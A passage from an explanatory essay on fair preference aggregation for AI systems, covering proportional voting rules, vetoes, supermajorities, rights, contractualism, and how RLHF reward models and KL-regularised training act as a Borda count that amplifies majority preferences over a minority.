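| 5 | 50 | 50 | Majority, on a tie |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | Minority |
| 7 | 130 | −30 | Majority |
| 8 | 120 | −20 | Majority |
| 9 | 110 | −10 | Majority |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | Majority |

After round ten every balance is back at zero, whether or not the ten win the tie in round five, and the cycle starts again. Either way, the ten win one round in ten and never lose more than ten in a row. A question on which everyone agrees changes no balance, since each person gains one credit and loses one. So nobody can use up the minority's turn by adding uncontroversial questions.

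The credit rule resembles Perpetual Consensus, one of Lackner's own rules. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) connects Perpetual Consensus to an apportionment method devised by the philosopher Gottlob Frege. Perpetual Consensus works well for two fixed blocs. In more complicated populations, it can violate even modest proportionality requirements, according to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023).

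Chandak and colleagues look for stronger guarantees that also cover groups that agree only some of the time. Under extended justified representation, if a group agrees in k rounds and has at least ℓ × n/k of the n voters, then some member must approve of at least ℓ decisions. The ten agree on all ten questions, and 1 × 100/10 = 10, so they can claim one decision. If they agreed on only five, they would need twenty members to claim one. A weaker version counts every decision that any member approves of, so each individual member may approve of fewer than ℓ. In one of their examples, two of four voters agree in all eight rounds. The weaker version accepts a sequence in which each of the two approves of only two decisions, because together they approve of four.

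One rule that meets the weaker version adapts a method that Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing Sweden's parliament. The supporters of each winning answer share a burden of 1 equally, and the rule picks the answer whose supporters would end up with the lowest individual burden. After eight majority wins, a ninth would raise the burden of each of the ninety to 9/90, the same as the 1/10 that each of the ten would bear after a first win. The ten therefore wait until round nine or ten for their first win, compared with round five or six under the credit rule. Both rules give them one win in ten rounds, so a developer who cares about how long the minority goes without a win has to consider when the wins come as well as how many there are.

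Proportional Approval Voting meets the stronger version, but it needs everyone's preferences on all the questions in advance. Each person's first win adds 1 to a total score, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on. Giving the ten one question instead of none subtracts 90 × 1/10 = 9 points and adds 10. Giving them a second subtracts 90 × 1/9 = 10 and adds only 5, so the score is highest when the ten get exactly one question. Chandak and colleagues report a later proof by Edith Elkind and others that no rule that decides each question as it comes up can always meet the stronger version. They also show that if the required group size were even slightly smaller, some populations would contain claims that no sequence of decisions could satisfy.

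Under all these rules, unlike random dictatorship, voters can gain by lying. Suppose everyone agrees on ten of every twenty questions. Under the credit rule, the ten minority voters could pretend to disagree on those questions, save their credits while the other ninety voters supply all the credits needed, and go back to voting honestly whenever their false answer was about to win. They would then win about two of the ten questions that really divide the groups, instead of one. Chandak and colleagues point out that, by an impossibility theorem, no proportional method is immune to such tactics. Majority voting on separate questions doesn't have this problem, because it keeps no record that anyone could exploit.

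#### Tests on ballots and learned preferences

Chandak and colleagues applied these rules to real ballots from elections in California and Colorado, where each voter voted on many offices and ballot measures at once. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option each time, and average satisfaction hardly fell. It would fall further with two fixed blocs of ninety and ten voters, where letting the ten decide one question in ten lowers the average success rate from 90% to 82%, the same as a random draw. The voters also filled in their ballots under the usual rules, so they had no reason to vote tactically against a proportional one.

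A second test had models vote on people's behalf, using data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about which group of people a self-driving car should injure when it cannot avoid injuring someone. Chandak and colleagues trained a separate preference model for each of 197 countries. In each of 100 rounds, every model voted for its favourite among 100 alternatives, which the researchers had selected to produce disagreement. For comparison, they trained one combined model on an equal number of responses from each country. The combined model chose the most popular option in 84% of rounds, and the proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally.

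This is useful evidence against expecting balanced training data to give each group its share of influence. But the voters in the experiment were countries, so minorities within a country had no vote of their own. A developer who wants to protect the ten this way first needs a model of the ten.

### The proportional veto

A rule can let a minority block some results instead of choosing some. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a share of the people should be able to veto the same share of the options. A group can block the largest whole number of options below its exact share. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives.

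*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank the options a, b, c and forty rank them b, c, a. The forty have a share of 1.2 options, so they can block one, and they block a. The sixty have a share of 1.8, so they can also block one, and they block c. This leaves b. Whether b is the right choice depends on the decision. Ianovski and Kondratev think a has a good case if the options are candidates for president, since sixty people prefer it, but that a would probably not stop the violence if the options are settlements of an armed conflict.

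On a single yes-or-no question, the ten in the running example have a share of 0.2 options and can block nothing, since they need at least eleven options to block one. They do far better if the options are the 1,024 possible packages of answers to ten such questions. The ten can then block 102 packages and the ninety can block 921. If everyone cares equally about each question, the ten can block all 56 packages in which they win two questions or fewer, and the ninety can block all 848 in which the ten win four or more. Every remaining package gives the ten three questions out of ten, which is three times their share of the population. This happens because evenly mixed packages are far more common than lopsided ones, so blocking the tenth of packages that are worst for the ten rules out most of those lopsided against them. With a hundred questions, the ten would win 44.

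Micha and Kizilkaya extend the veto to whole rankings. A ranking keeps every option, so a group can only keep options away from the top. They prove that a ranking limits how many jointly opposed options appear near the top exactly when the reversed ranking, judged by everyone's reversed preferences, meets their repaired guarantee of representation for solid coalitions.

#### Combining policies

An AI system that can vary its behaviour at random has infinitely many possible policies, so Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, measure their volume instead of counting them. They describe each policy by how often the system would take each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a geometric shape, and a tenth of the people can block a tenth of its volume. For one yes-or-no question, the shape is a line from never giving the majority's answer to always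 giving it. The minority of ten block every policy that gives that answer more than 90% of the time, and the majority of ninety block every policy that gives it less often. The remaining policy gives it 90% of the time, as random dictatorship does. But if the method treats ten questions as one shape, and everyone again cares about them equally, the minority get their way on about 3.8 of the ten questions on average.

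The method is attractive because its vetoes need no common unit of utility, since what someone blocks depends only on which policies she prefers. In practice, each person in turn removes her share of the volume. The system then picks the remaining policy with the highest total utility, with each person's utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1. The last step therefore relies on a convention for comparing people's utilities, but only to choose among policies that no one vetoed.

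Alamdari and colleagues tested other volume-based rules, though not the veto itself, on a simulated inspector who can check only one of five warehouses at a time. Ten simulated parties cared about different warehouses, and the size of their penalties varied at random. Inequality was measured with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. Maximising the total across parties produced an index of about 0.20. The most equal rule, which placed every party as high as possible in its own ordering of the policies, produced an index of 0.06. The comparison assumes that differences in the size of the penalties are meaningless. If an incident really hurts one party ten times as much as another, a method that ignores the difference leaves out something important.

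### Condensing many rankings into a few

A developer cannot train a separate reward model for every person on earth, but could train a few that represent the population. In Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, the task is to replace n rankings with k rankings that preserve the original pattern of opinion. They study three guarantees:

- If a share of people put an option near the top, about the same share of the k rankings should do so (positional proportionality).
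- If a share of people prefer one option to another, about the same share of the k rankings should do so (pairwise proportionality).
- If a share of people put the same set of options at the top, about the same share of the k rankings should do so (proportionality for solid coalitions).

"About the same" means rounding down to a whole number of rankings. Halpern and colleagues prove that the first and third guarantees can each always be met on its own, and they give fast methods for doing so. The second guarantee fails for some population whenever k is at least two and n is at least k + 2. It can fail because each demand concerns only one pair of options, but every output must be a consistent ranking, and the demands can form interlocking loops that the k rankings cannot satisfy together. Their example has four people, two output rankings and 24 options. A computer search found no failure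 for four people and two rankings with seven options or fewer, so failures may be rare in practice.

Pairwise proportionality also becomes possible if people's preferences have a simple structure, such as single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction.

This difficulty does not arise with the ninety and the ten. With ten output rankings, nine copies of the majority's ranking and one of the minority's meet all three guarantees exactly. With five, each ranking stands for twenty people, so the guarantees do not entitle the ten to a ranking, and all five can be the majority's. Even with ten rankings, if ten reward models then decide each question by majority vote, the minority's model loses nine to one every time. So even when condensing the population preserves the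 minority's view, the later decision still needs a proportional rule.

### Is one decision in ten a fair share?

Winning a tenth of the decisions may give a minority much more or much less than a tenth of what matters to it. If each of the ten members has 0.91 at stake on the first question, as before, the credit rule has them lose that question and win the fifth or sixth, which is worth only 0.01 to each of them. They have still received their share by number of decisions. Proportional Approval Voting fails in the same way because it treats every win as equal.

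The better reply is to let people decide when to use their influence, as in storable votes, which researchers have tried with human voters. This again takes into account how strongly people feel, and it limits exaggeration because anyone who uses more influence on one question has less left for the rest. Another reply is to weight the questions by importance, but a single set of weights for everyone, such as the one in Qiu's model, would not help here because the first question is important only to the ten.

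Whoever sets the agenda can influence the result under all of these rules. Under the credit rule, unanimous questions have no effect but trivial contested ones do, so an organiser who can see the credit balances could schedule a trivial dispute for the round in which the ten are due to win. With the veto, even the number of wordings for each option can decide the result. Suppose the ninety want "yes", the ten want "no", and the list contains one wording of "yes" and ten of "no". The ten's share of the eleven wordings is 1.1, so they can block the only "yes". The ninety can block nine, which leaves one "no".

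This problem arises in practice with language models. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey of social choice and alignment that a model often produces one substantive answer in many slightly different forms, and that the number of forms depends on how someone sampled and filtered the answers. Developers can merge exact copies, but deciding when two similar answers are the same is harder. For sequences of decisions, a developer could fix the agenda before anyone votes, or give the minority some control over the order. Both remedies reduce manipulation by the organiser, but neither gives an objective way to count decisions.

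Counting decisions is hardest when the same question comes up again and again. If the system must decide thousands of times whether to warn a third party of a danger, it could give the ten their share by staying silent in one case out of ten. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1986 to what he called checkerboard laws, such as a ban on abortion that applied only to women born in even-numbered years. Such a law gives each side a share, but most people would reject it, including many who would prefer a ban for everyone to no ban. A defender of proportionality can answer that groups should take turns across different questions and settle each one consistently. That leaves far fewer turns, so much more depends on which questions the ten win.

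The most serious objection is that proportional rules can let a minority gravely harm other people. If five of the 100 want the system to help them harass the other 95, a rule that gives each group its turn will eventually let them. Chandak and colleagues suggest that proportional rules could replace the bargaining in Bostrom's parliament. That would remove the reward for threats, but a fanatic who is one person in a hundred would be owed one decision in a hundred, and a single decision might be enough to do grave harm.

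The proportional veto is safer in this respect. With twenty options, the ninety-five can block eighteen and the five can block none, so the ninety-five can rule out harassment unless nearly every option involves it. But their protection depends on their numbers. If the five wanted to harass one person and nobody else cared, she could block an option only if there were more than a hundred options.

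A defender of proportionality can reply that groups should take turns only over options that gravely harm nobody. This seems right, and most people would understand taking turns that way. But someone must first decide which harms are grave enough to exclude an option. The groups cannot safely take turns deciding that, because the five would eventually get a turn.

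## Rights, vetoes and supermajorities

Democracies usually rule out the most serious harms in advance by writing rights into a constitution and requiring a supermajority to change them. Such rules can stop a majority from getting what it wants, so they need a justification. A common one is that a group that always loses is wronged even when every vote is fair.

### Why permanent losing might be a wrong

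The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011) argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a society cannot show all its members that it treats them as equals by acting on one group's idea of justice, because others will think that idea mistaken. But it can show this by giving everyone an equal say in making the law, freedom to live by their own convictions, and a minimum of economic resources. Christiano calls this public equality because people can see that they have it despite their other disagreements.

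The ten have an equal vote, but the results give them little reason to believe that anyone regards them as equals. Su (2019), in *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*, recounts Christiano's view that persistent minorities are alienated, unable to correct the majority's biases or make sense of the norms that govern them. Christiano would reform the voting rules so that these minorities get their way at least some of the time. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a majority has no authority to violate democratic or liberal rights, whereas creating a persistent minority only weakens its authority. Su objects that this approach has no objective standard for how much losing is too much.

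The legal scholar Lani Guinier reached a similar conclusion in her 1994 book *The Tyranny of the Majority*. She describes a puzzle in a children's magazine in which four children want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. Tag would win a vote, but her young son answered that they would play both, one after the other. Guinier argues that majority rule is fair when the losers can expect a turn later, which gives them a reason to keep taking part.

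Abizadeh argues that a persistent minority is wronged because its members have less power. Each of the ninety people in the majority has eighty-nine others who reliably vote as she does. She doesn't control them, but he argues that their support gives her a "power of numbers" that each of the ten in the minority lacks. On this view, rules that depart from formal equality, such as federalism, can make people's power more equal overall.

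Ingham and Kolodny test this claim on their plebiscites about white supremacy. If one white voter switches to no, the other two million still vote yes, and his vote achieves nothing. If one black voter switches to yes, she joins the winning side and contributes almost exactly as much to the result as any white voter does. Whichever way they vote, then, a black voter could achieve about as much as a white voter. One white voter's switch doesn't cause the others to switch. If it did, Abizadeh's conclusion would follow. Ingham and Kolodny give the example of a man who prays for rain only on mornings when rain is forecast. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather.

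In another of their examples, the first of five voters usually votes alone against the other four. Occasionally she and two of them outvote the remaining two, and then her vote is decisive. The fifth voter is always one of four winners or one of two losers, so his vote is never decisive, although he belongs to the structural majority.

This criticism seems right about individual power, but the ten can complain without claiming to have less of it. They can object to what the decisions do to them, or to the power of the ninety as a group. Federalism would not help them much here, because it works by letting a group be the majority somewhere, and the ten questions each need one answer for everybody.

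### The majoritarian reply

Majoritarians answer that the ten already have an equal say, and that any rule that lets them win gives them a greater one. Hyland, in *Majority rule*, starts from the premise that everyone is equally entitled to have their interests satisfied. When not everyone can be satisfied, the majority's option satisfies more people than the minority's. If the ten won a question by 10 votes to 90, each of their votes would count more than nine times as much as each vote on the other side.

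Both sides of this dispute believe in equality, but one applies it to each question and the other to the whole series of questions. If the minority of ten wins one question in ten, its members have more than an equal say on that question, but over all ten questions each of the ninety in the majority still gets her way nine times as often as each of them. Christiano argues that people should have an equal say because they have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops overall, which is a reason to look at the whole series. A majoritarian can reply that nobody votes on a series, and that if a rule adjusts votes according to past losses, someone has to decide which losses count.

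Su instead proposes keeping majority rule but requiring public justification, in which the majority must answer the minority's arguments. This should help most when the ten and the ninety disagree about facts, since the ninety may learn something. If the ninety listen carefully and still disagree on moral grounds, the ten will still lose the vote, but they will have better evidence that the ninety took them seriously.

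### Majority rule for people who don't know their side

Majoritarians can also appeal to an argument that Douglas Rae put forward in 1969 and Michael Taylor proved as a theorem the same year. Among rules that require a set number of votes, a simple majority gives people who don't know which side they will take the lowest long-run chance of supporting a proposal that fails or opposing one that passes.

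Suppose x of n people support a proposal. If it passes, x people get their way, and if it fails, n − x do, so passing it satisfies more people exactly when x is more than half of n. No other threshold can satisfy more people on average, so none can give a person who is equally likely to be any of the n people a better chance of getting her way. In the coin-toss case with 101 people, requiring 68 votes instead of a simple majority lowers her chance from 54% to barely more than 50%, because proposals then almost never pass and she gets her way only when she opposes them.

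In Taylor's setting, everyone faces the same odds from one proposal to the next, so the average across the group also describes each person's experience. With two fixed blocs, the average is calculated the same way but no longer describes each person's experience. The ten already know which side they will be on, so an average across both blocs gives them no reason to accept the rule.

The theorem also assumes that a passed proposal hurts each opponent as much as a failed one hurts each supporter. If a passed proposal hurts each opponent c times as much, total harm is lowest when proposals pass only with more than c/(1 + c) of the vote. That threshold is one half when c is 1, two thirds when c is 2, and nine tenths when c is 9. Someone could therefore use the theorem's reasoning to argue for letting the ten block changes, but they would have to show that unwanted changes are at least nine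 times as harmful to each opponent as missed improvements are to each supporter.

### How high the threshold would have to be

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock based their case for thresholds above one half partly on unequal harms. They weighed external costs, which a person suffers when others pass policies she opposes, against decision-making costs, the time and effort people spend reaching agreement. External costs fall as more votes are required, and they disappear under unanimity because she can then block any policy she opposes. Decision-making costs rise as more votes are required. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two.

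For example, let p be the share of votes required, and suppose external costs are E(1 − p)² and decision-making costs are Dp². The total is lowest when p = E/(E + D). If E is three times D, the best rule requires 75% of the votes. The best rule requires more than 90% only if E is more than nine times D.

Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, shows how much the best rule depends on the shape of the two cost curves. In the example, each additional required vote reduces external costs by less than the one before it and raises decision-making costs by more. If both patterns are reversed, the total cost is lowest at one extreme, so the best rule is either unanimity or no collective decision, with each person choosing privately. Buchanan and Tullock noted that when a policy threatens people's basic rights or property, external costs may stay high until the rule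 is close to unanimity.

When the ninety agree, the external costs to the ten are the same at every threshold from 51 votes to 90, because the ninety can pass anything without them. At 91 votes, the ten can block every proposal they oppose. A developer who adopted a two-thirds rule as a compromise would therefore slow decisions that divide the ninety without protecting the ten from a united ninety.

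| Votes needed to change the default | Smallest group that can block a change | Votes the ten need from the ninety to obtain a change |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 41 |
| 67 | 34 | 57 |
| 91 | 10 | 81 |
| 100 | 1 | 90 |

Even at 91 votes, the protection is fragile because the ninety need only one of the ten to change sides. They could offer that person something she wants and ignore the other nine. The rule also lets any other ten people block a change, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from a hundred. If the system already does something that harms the minority, ten members of the majority can keep it that way, even if the other eighty agree that it should stop.

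How much the ten gain therefore depends on the default, the answer that stands when no proposal gets enough votes. If they favour the default on five questions and oppose it on the other five, a 91-vote threshold gives them only the first five. The proportional veto, by contrast, lets groups strike out options without treating any of them as the default. Choosing a default is especially contentious when an AI system receives a request, because refusing it and fulfilling it are both actions. Somebody has to decide which of the two needs 91 votes, and that decision determines the outcome whenever the blocs disagree.

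### Protection from shifting majorities

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that simple majority rule protects minorities better than any supermajority rule does. He imagines eight voters split into sides of three, three and two. Under majority rule a proposal needs five votes, so any two sides can pass one together, and the smallest side has as much bargaining power as the others. If a proposal needs six votes, it passes only when both larger sides support it. Neither can turn to the smallest side instead, so the smallest side has no influence.

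He also proves in general that, among thresholds above one half, a simple majority gives a person the best guarantee about the worst outcome she might be unable to overturn. If she could find the 60 allies needed to replace an outcome under a 61-vote rule, she could also replace it under a 60-vote rule, which requires one ally fewer. Raising the threshold can therefore add to the outcomes she cannot overturn but never remove any.

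McGann thinks this guarantee is valuable because majorities are unstable. When majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, an excluded group can break up the winning coalition by offering some of its members a better deal. The group can also give way on issues it cares little about in return for support on a vital one, so nobody has to measure how strongly it feels. James Madison similarly hoped that large republics would contain too many competing interests for one majority to stay together.

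The ten can do none of this while the ninety stay united. Any coalition of 51 that includes one of the ten must also include at least 41 of the ninety, who already have what they want. The worst package for the ten is therefore secure even under majority rule. McGann's theorem still holds, but it gives the ten the lowest possible guarantee. The ten also cannot trade their votes on the other nine questions, because the ninety would win those anyway. If the ninety split into two parties of 45, neither could pass anything alone, and both would have a reason to seek the ten's votes.

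McGann's measure also includes only a person's ability to overturn an outcome, not the ability to prevent one. If the ten already like the default, a threshold of 91 helps them by letting them block changes to it. McGann replies that nobody can know which defaults will become harmful over the life of a constitution, because a law's effects can change while its wording stays the same. Computers, for example, changed the effects of old laws on data privacy. This is a good reason not to protect every existing rule, but a weaker reason not to protect a few basic liberties whose value is unlikely to change.

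### Taking matters out of the count

Rights protect specific interests, whichever answer is the default. Gabriel describes them as claims that individuals hold against collectives. He says these claims resist aggregation and mark out things that nobody may do to the people who hold them. If each of the ten has a right to practise her religion, she may do so whether ninety people or ninety million would prefer her to stop. One person has the same protection as ten, and she doesn't have to show that she cares more than her opponents do.

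Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even minimal rights can conflict with the Pareto condition. In his example, two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content. One, a prude, would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other, whom Sen calls lewd, would like to read it, but he would rather make the prude read it.

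| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. The prude's right puts "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". The lewd man's right puts "the lewd man reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men would rather have the prude read it than have the lewd man read it, so the Pareto condition puts "the prude reads it" above "the lewd man reads it". These three rankings form a cycle, so every option loses to another. Sen's theorem is that no procedure can accept all possible preferences, satisfy the Pareto condition, give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, and always avoid such cycles.

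Sen's circle needs only two rankings, unlike a Condorcet cycle, so two blocs can produce it. The ninety could take the prude's role and the ten the lewd man's, with an optional feature of the AI system in place of the book. The conflict arises because each side has preferences about what the other does in private, which is common when people disagree about morality.

One response is to set aside unanimous preferences that depend on such meddling. Another, from Robert Nozick, is that rights limit the available options before anyone ranks them. The prude then leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it, although both would have preferred the reverse. The two men could also make a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man doesn't. But enforcing it would mean checking what each man reads in private, which the rights were supposed to prevent.

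Sen's theorem has a narrower practical consequence for developers than the impossibility Mishra drew from it. A weighted sum with positive weights satisfies the Pareto condition, so changing the weights cannot make it respect these rights in every case. To guarantee the rights, a developer has to impose them as limits on the sum and accept that the system will occasionally reject a change that everyone wants. Gabriel warned in 2020 that such limits may be hard to guarantee in a system that learns by maximising a score. The most promising method he found required developers to specify every limit in advance, and even then the system respected them only approximately.

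### Which protections a majority should accept

Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, offer a test of which limits on majorities are legitimate. They place individual liberties and the democratic process beyond a majority's reach. The liberties include freedom of speech and conscience, the right to vote and equality before the law. The democratic process needs protection because a temporary majority could otherwise rewrite the rules so that it never lost power. They leave elections and ordinary legislation to majorities. In their view, a limit supports democracy if it protects liberty or fair competition, but undermines it if it lets a minority win office or permanently block ordinary laws.

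Thailand's Senate fails this test. After the 2023 election, a coalition with 312 of the 500 elected seats tried to choose a prime minister, but 250 military-appointed senators also voted, and the coalition's candidate lost. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that such arrangements often come from powerful groups that design a constitution as they give up power. Barry Weingast has defended strong protections for powerful minorities, arguing that they might otherwise overthrow the democracy. That argument favours minorities with armies or great wealth and gives little reason to protect people as weak as the ten.

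The same caution applies to AI systems, because a company's owners are also a small group that might want a veto. But the test gives the ten only part of what Christiano thinks they deserve. They would keep their basic liberties and a fair chance to persuade others, but the ninety would still outvote them on every ordinary question.

Someone must also decide which questions involve basic liberties. Levitsky and Ziblatt expect that people will always dispute the boundary, and they criticise courts that strike down ordinary laws on debatable grounds. Christiano accepts judicial review if judges reliably strike down clear violations of public equality and let other laws stand. He treats whether they do so as an empirical question, and he isn't sure that courts in the United States meet both conditions. Whoever enforces limits on an AI system would need to meet the same two conditions.

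The rights could come from principles that different moral traditions already share. Google DeepMind (2020), presenting Gabriel's work, considers human rights particularly promising because they have wide international support and a basis in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Such rights would protect the ten against abuses that nearly everyone condemns, but would help them less when they claim a right that the ninety don't recognise, because there would be no consensus to appeal to.

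### Principles that each person could accept

Several philosophers would replace summed preferences with principles that developers can justify to each person affected. This approach draws on contractualism, the view that a principle is right if nobody could reasonably reject it as a basis for living together. Gabriel and Keeling apply it to AI in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), arguing that instructions to follow users' intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, give a system too little guidance when several people's claims conflict. They propose that systems follow principles that come from fair processes and meet a standard of public justification.

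Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Most users would enjoy it, so adding up their answers would favour building it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might instead have a veto, because mutual respect requires taking their claim to their own work seriously. Only people with a particular kind of claim would have this veto, which avoids a defect of the 91-vote rule, that any ten people can block a decision for any reason. The five who want to harass the other ninety-five would have no veto, because their victims could reasonably reject a principle that permitted the harassment.

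Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what to do when people cannot agree. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own. In other cases, developers could rely on the agreement people would hypothetically reach, or the parties could negotiate at least minimal safety standards. Only the last two options are possible for the ten shared questions, and negotiation favours whoever can manage without a deal. The majority of ninety can, so a bargain might give the minority of ten almost nothing. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest basing such agreements on impartial deliberation, which could weigh the minority's reasons even though the minority has nothing to trade.

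Even impartial people would need a way to compare claims of different strengths. In the earlier example, each of the ten has three units of welfare at stake and each of the ninety has one. Adding up the units favours the ninety. Contractualists usually compare one person's complaint with another's, three units against one, which favours the ten. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment, draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and it recommends some randomness in decisions. If each person's chance in a draw were proportional to the strength of her claim, the ten would win a quarter of the time (30 in 120).

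If every individual has the same amount at stake, comparing one person's complaint with another's produces a tie. Some contractualists would let the number of people on each side break it, and the ten would then lose every such question, as they do under majority rule. The ten could object that they can reasonably reject a rule under which they never win. The ninety could answer that any other rule would, for the sake of a few, make most people accept an answer they oppose. Contractualism requires a judgement about which of these objections is reasonable, and the two groups may disagree about that too.

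## What training on pooled comparisons does to a minority

A developer who uses standard RLHF never has to choose among weighted sums, turns, vetoes and rights, because the training procedure already acts as a voting rule. One can derive that rule with some short algebra by assuming that the developer has unlimited comparisons, the reward model can give each answer whatever score fits best, and training reaches its exact optimum.

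### The reward model as a Borda count

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, r(y) and r(z):

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90%. The developer chooses the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss,

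L = the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))),

which is large when losing answers have higher scores than the answers that beat them.

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z.

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, the left-hand side is an increasing function of y's reward, and the function is the same for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward, so the reward model ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on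 ranking the players in a tournament.

### When a compromise wins and when a minority disappears

A Borda count can favour a compromise. Suppose sixty people rank three answers A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, so its score, the average of its win rates, is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its score is 0.7. The reward model ranks B first because nobody ranks it last, even though sixty people prefer A. Critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland answers for the same reason.

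With these two rankings, the compromise wins only if the majority is smaller than two thirds. At 90 to 10, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.55.

The result also depends on which answers the developer happened to sample. If there were nine answers like C instead of one, B would score 0.91 and overtake A, even with a 90–10 split. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone must still decide what counts as a near-copy.

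When there are only two answers, an answer's Borda score is its share of the vote, and no compromise is available. A 2024 paper on "hidden context" by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the Borda result for RLHF and gave an example of the harm this can do. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks its customers which content they prefer. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer content that isn't about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The trained chatbot therefore gives less information about the grants, which hurts the students who need them.

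Hidden context is anything that affects people's feedback but is unavailable to the reward model, such as the customer's income here. Suppose ninety customers each gain 1 from the other content and ten each gain 20 from information about grants. The answer about grants has the larger total gain, 200 compared with 90, but its Borda score is only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the other answer. The company could let the chatbot ask about income and advise each student accordingly, but that would not help with the ten shared questions.

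If developers take a majority vote on each comparison first, as many do, a 60% share counts as 100%, and an answer's Borda score becomes the fraction of its contests that it wins. Voting theorists call this Copeland's rule. In the example with sixty and forty people, A wins both its contests and B wins one, so A comes first and the compromise loses. (With labels this clear-cut, the best-fitting scores would grow without limit, but a small penalty on large scores keeps them finite without changing their order.)

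### How the KL penalty turns a majority into near-certainty

In the last step of RLHF, the developer trains a policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far these probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

Consider one yes-or-no question. Moving a little probability from the minority's answer to the majority's raises the average score in proportion to the gap between their scores. It raises the penalty in proportion to β times the logarithm of how much the odds have already changed. At the optimum the two effects are equal, so

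odds on the majority's answer = starting odds × e^(score gap/β).

With only two answers, the Bradley–Terry fit sets the gap between their scores to log(90/10). If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's odds of giving the majority's answer are the ratio of the two groups' sizes raised to the power 1/β, or (90/10)^(1/β). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the odds are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one.

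| Split of opinion | Minority's chance at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 60 to 40 | 40% | 1.7% | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 90 to 10 | 10% | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 3 × 10⁹⁵ |

Starting with a model that already made the ten's answer more likely would barely help them. Even if it made their answer a million times as likely as the majority's, training at β = 0.1 would still leave the majority's answer about 3,500 times as likely as theirs.

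The amplification favours the highest-scoring answer, even when that answer is a compromise. In the earlier example, with groups of sixty and forty people, the best-fitting score for B is about 0.31 higher than the score for A, so at β = 0.1 the policy gives B about 21 times as often as A.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would make the loss worse, because the policy would then always give the top-scoring answer. The penalty's weight, β, controls both how far the model may move from its starting behaviour and how evenly it spreads its answers. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 would give the ten people in the minority their 10% of answers, but it would also shrink the effect of every preference that all 100 people share.

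Amplification is useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and that much of this is thought to be random error. If the ten had misclicked, a policy that almost never gave their answer would be right. But the formula contains only the size of each group, so a moral objection has the same effect as a misclick.

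These odds have the same form as the isoelastic rule's odds of 9^(1/ρ), with β in place of ρ. At β = 1 the policy matches the Nash product, and as β approaches zero it approaches the plain sum. The match requires exactly two answers, a starting policy that gives them equal probability, annotators who always choose their own group's answer, and utilities equal to each person's chance of getting her preferred answer. It is coincidental, because the penalty measures distance from the starting model, not anyone's welfare. If the starting model favoured the majority's answer by nine to one, a very large β would keep that answer's probability near 90%, whereas a very large ρ would bring it near 50% regardless of the starting model.

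### Averaging people's values

A developer could instead learn each person's values separately and average them. Noothigattu and others proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars. They described each outcome by features, such as how many pedestrians die, and estimated how much weight each person gave each feature. The car would then use the average of everyone's weights.

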